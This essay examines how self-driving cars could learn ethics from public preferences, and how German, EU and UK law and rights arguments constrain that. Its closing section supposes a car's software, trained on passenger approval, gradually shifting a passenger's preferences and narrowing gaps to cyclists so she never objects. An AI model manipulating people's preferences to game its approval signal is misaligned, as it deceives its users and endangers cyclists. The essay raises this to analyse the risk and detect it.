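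*An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion to guide public policy* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail one way to combine expert and public judgment. Experts first choose the features that may matter. Researchers write scenarios in which those features conflict, members of the public say what the car should do, and the majority decides each scenario. A program then uses inductive logic programming, which learns logical conditions from examples, to look for a rule that reproduces the majority's decisions. The result should be a rule that a car can follow and people can read.

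They tried the method on 16 Moral Machine scenarios with about 15,500 answers. In each one, the car had to hit either one pedestrian or two. One side was male and the other female, and only one was crossing legally. The majority spared whoever was crossing legally in all 16, even in the eight where this meant killing two people to save one.

The program did not quite learn the simple policy "spare whoever is crossing legally". It gave each action one point for every legal crosser spared and subtracted one for every illegal crosser spared. In all 16 decisions, the majority's choice was ahead by three points. The learned rule reproduces these decisions by accepting any action that is no more than two points behind, if it also meets some conditions about the numbers of women, men and children. But if one man were crossing legally and another illegally, the rule would accept hitting either of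 them, because sparing the jaywalker is only two points behind.

The researchers also offered a second rule to state the policy more clearly. They appear to have derived this rule from invented answers they had used earlier to demonstrate the method, and it accepts either action in all eight scenarios with adults. They found the policy they report by looking at the majority's answers, which is easy with 16 scenarios but would be much harder with thousands.

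Awad and his co-authors suggest that the policy could help settle when a car may put its occupants before people who had no part in creating the danger. But the 16 scenarios put only pedestrians at risk, so the answers provide no evidence about how to treat occupants. The experts' choice of features also matters a great deal. The researchers included gender without defending its use in policy, and the learned rule included it even though legality alone would have reproduced every decision. They concede that they have no method for choosing features, and suggest that citizens could propose them and experts could screen the list.

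They want experts to set the limits and public opinion to decide only when the experts cannot agree. This would make it harder for a majority to impose its interests on a minority, but it would give a lot of power to whoever appoints the experts.

### A goal function from Dutch students

Reed (2021) wants governments to define ethical goal functions, formulas that score a car's behavior by how well it serves a society's values. Manufacturers would then design cars to score well. Different regions could have different functions, and governments could revise them in response to feedback.

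In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) fitted a function of this kind to people's choices. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, mostly students aged 18 to 24, and analysed the answers of the 87 who passed their checks. Each participant completed 24 of 30 choice tasks. In each task, they could choose one of two things a car could do, or neither.

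A table described each action by six attributes:

- physical harm
- psychological harm
- how responsible the victim was for the danger
- how much of a full life the victim had already lived
- whether the car's action broke the law, and how seriously
- environmental harm

In 12 of the tasks, both actions would seriously injure or kill someone, and in the other 18, neither would cause more than a minor injury. The researchers never paired a severe outcome with a mild one, because they expected participants to avoid the severe harm and ignore everything else.

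Their function has two stages. If one action would do severe harm and the other would not, the car takes the milder one. Otherwise it adds up the weights for the six attributes for each action and takes the action with the higher total. The researchers estimated these weights with a multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options, and used separate weights for severe and mild cases. They set the first-stage rule themselves, based on a pilot study. The main study could not test this rule because no task offered a choice between severe and milder harm.

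Some of the weights have disturbing consequences. In severe cases, the weight was about −0.70 for a death and +0.46 for a serious injury. A separate weight for responsibility was −1.90 if the victim had no responsibility for the danger and zero if the victim was fully responsible. Killing a fully responsible person therefore scores −0.70, while seriously injuring a blameless one scores −1.44. If the two actions were otherwise the same, the car would kill the responsible person rather than injure the blameless one.

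Participants may not have wanted this, since many questioned whether more responsible people should suffer worse injuries. Many of the estimated weights were also strongly correlated, so the model had trouble separating the effects of different attributes. The researchers then simplified both models to about 14 weights each. The simplified models correctly predicted 63.8% of unseen choices between two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure therefore does not test the larger set of weights that the paper discusses in detail.

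Participants also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Gros and her co-authors suggest looking for groups of people with similar values and fitting a separate function for each group. A manufacturer would still need a way to choose between the functions.

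The sample has an unusual advantage in that only 8% of participants mainly travelled by car, while 36% mainly cycled and 19% mainly walked. A car that learned from them would learn largely from people outside cars rather than from its owner. But the study did not compare the answers of drivers and cyclists, so it can't show whether how participants travelled changed the weights.

The study describes its function as the first empirical version of an ethical framework for AVs. That claim is too strong, because Noothigattu and colleagues had fitted weights to moral choices about cars in 2017. The newer study is more useful for its attributes, because its participants weighed responsibility and legality directly instead of choosing between an executive and a homeless person.

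### The feedback loop

Gros and her co-authors want to revise the function repeatedly through what they call a socio-technological feedback loop, which has four parts. Governance sets legal and moral limits, design turns society's preferences into rules for the car, development builds and checks the system, and operation adapts it to particular conditions and reports what happens. Next, they plan to show people the function's decisions in simulations, explain the reasons for them, and ask whether the decisions are acceptable. If people kept objecting to how the function treated responsibility, for example, the researchers would change that part.

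One piece of feedback has already changed the design. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025), 100 participants rated how relevant various attributes were to traffic scenarios and could suggest others. They suggested environmental harm, and the team included it in the choice tasks. But nobody appears to have run the whole loop, in which a car drives by the function and the public judges its decisions and has them changed. The article on the choice tasks describes this as future work, and Gros's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (2026), still presents it as a foundation for further research.

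The earlier article also proposes that a governing body appoint "experiencers", people chosen to represent society's values. In practice, the researchers recruited people on campus and paid them €10 each. A government would have to decide how many cyclists, children's representatives or disabled pedestrians to appoint, and that decision could affect the weights as much as any of the mathematics.

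### What the law already fixes

Some values are not open to learning because the law has settled them. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted 20 rules in 2017. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but under the same rule, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't. An explanation of the rules adds that the driver's well-being can't come last either. Awad and colleagues fairly call this inconclusive, since it gives a planner no answer when five people are on one side and one is on the other.

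Germany made part of this binding in 2021, when its act on autonomous driving amended the Road Traffic Act. The amended law covers level 4 vehicles in approved operating areas. Their crash-avoidance systems must give the highest priority to protecting human life, and must not weigh lives by personal characteristics when every option endangers someone. The act doesn't specify whether a car should save the larger number. *How to regulate moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) discusses what the act regulates about such dilemmas and what it omits.

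The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain the same ban on weighing personal characteristics. Such vehicles therefore couldn't use the function by Gros and her co-authors without changes, because one of its attributes is how much of a full life the victim has lived, which depends largely on age. The rules also forbid a car from prioritizing the protection of people inside it over that of people outside it, which excludes the egoist setting on Contissa's knob. They don't apply to level 2 cars.

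Britain chose a general standard in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Ministers must consult organisations that represent road users, the industry and road safety interests, so cyclists' groups can take part. The act has no rule about choosing between victims. Its standard is close to the duty of care that Gerdes proposed, and it also leaves open how much room a careful driver gives a cyclist. The government aims to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

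Other rules cover software that changes after a car is sold. UN Regulation 156, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, requires manufacturers to have a system for managing updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer needs an extension of the approval or a new one. The manufacturer must also keep records of which software each vehicle has.

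A company that retrains its software centrally can follow this procedure, because it can test one version and send it to every car. A car that learned from its owner on the road would be harder to approve, because each car could end up with different weights. A manufacturer might get around this by asking the authority to approve a range of behaviour. For example, if the authority allowed the car to pass cyclists at any distance from 1.5 to 2 metres, the owner's feedback could change the distance within that range, but the authority would still set the minimum.

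### Rights that a majority cannot vote away

Germany's ban reflects an objection to crowd-sourcing that better surveys would not resolve. If people have an equal right to life, a government can't let cars protect someone less because she is old, no matter how many voters approve. Mrinalini Kochupillai, Christoph Lütge and Franziska Poszler argued in 2020 that basing cars' behaviour on the Moral Machine's findings would violate human rights law and human dignity. Lütge had served on the German commission, and Poszler later worked on the risk-based planner with Geisslinger.

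This argument is especially strong under German constitutional law. In 2006, the country's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects. The case of a car that swerves into a bystander to save five people is somewhat different, because the manufacturer writes the rule years earlier without knowing whom it will affect. Each person might even be safer under such a rule. But a state that required it would be choosing in advance to sacrifice people who had done nothing to cause the danger.

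Bracanović makes a similar point with an imaginary ethics committee that can freeze time just before a crash and take as long as it likes to decide who should die. He argues that the committee would still be using people merely as a means if it didn't ask those involved. On this view, careful deliberation by experts has the same fault as choosing quickly on a website.

The objection is strongest against rules that rank people. It doesn't rule out deciding democratically how fast cars may pass parked vehicles or how much delay to accept for a cyclist's safety. Voters and councils already influence these choices when they argue about speed limits. But these votes can be unfair to a minority. If 90 of 100 people drive and 10 cycle, averaging their preferred weights gives cyclists a tenth of the influence over close passes, even though they bear most of the risk. A limit on how much risk any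 group has to bear would protect cyclists better, but only if it were set before the vote.

### When the car changes what people want

Riding in the car may change the values it is meant to learn, which we have so far treated as fixed. Suppose a passenger wants the car to leave cyclists 1.5 metres of space, but it leaves them one metre. Each month, as she gets used to this, her preference moves 20% of the way towards what the car does, while the software moves 5% of the way towards her preference. They eventually meet at 1.1 metres. If she instead adjusts by 5% a month and the software by 20%, they meet at 1.4 metres.

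She ends up satisfied in both cases, and her ratings would show that the car had learned what she wanted. But the distance depends on whether she or the software changed faster. The cyclist's preference doesn't affect it, and he may still want 1.5 metres.

Getting used to something isn't always a mistake. A nervous passenger may learn from a year of safe driving that the car does not need to brake for every pedestrian on the pavement. Her new preference reflects something true about the car. If she has only stopped noticing close passes, she has learned nothing about how dangerous they are. She takes over less often in both cases, so a program that learns from her takeovers can't distinguish them.

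The problem gets worse if developers train software to maximise a passenger's approval over months or years. The software could do this by driving as she wishes, or by narrowing the gap to cyclists a centimetre at a time, so that no single pass bothers her enough to intervene. Training could favour the second method without anyone intending it, because her approval counts the same however the software obtained it. A program that only fits weights to last week's feedback has no incentive to change her preferences, but it can still learn preferences that the car's driving has changed.

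A single survey avoids this because it collects answers only once. The Moral Machine collected most of its answers before many people had ridden in a driverless car, so the cars had little chance to shape them. But a survey's answers go out of date. Gros and her co-authors want their loop to continue as society's values change, but after several rounds, many of the people judging the cars would have grown up with cars designed in earlier rounds. If the public then agreed with the goal function, that would be weaker evidence that the function was right, since the public's values might have shifted towards it.

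Developers could look for this effect by keeping some cars on the old weights and comparing their passengers' views with those of passengers in updated cars. They could also ask the same questions of people in towns without self-driving cars, and of cyclists who had recently been passed by one. If the groups' answers grew further apart over time, the cars might be changing people's preferences. Developers would still have to decide whose answers to use for the next update.
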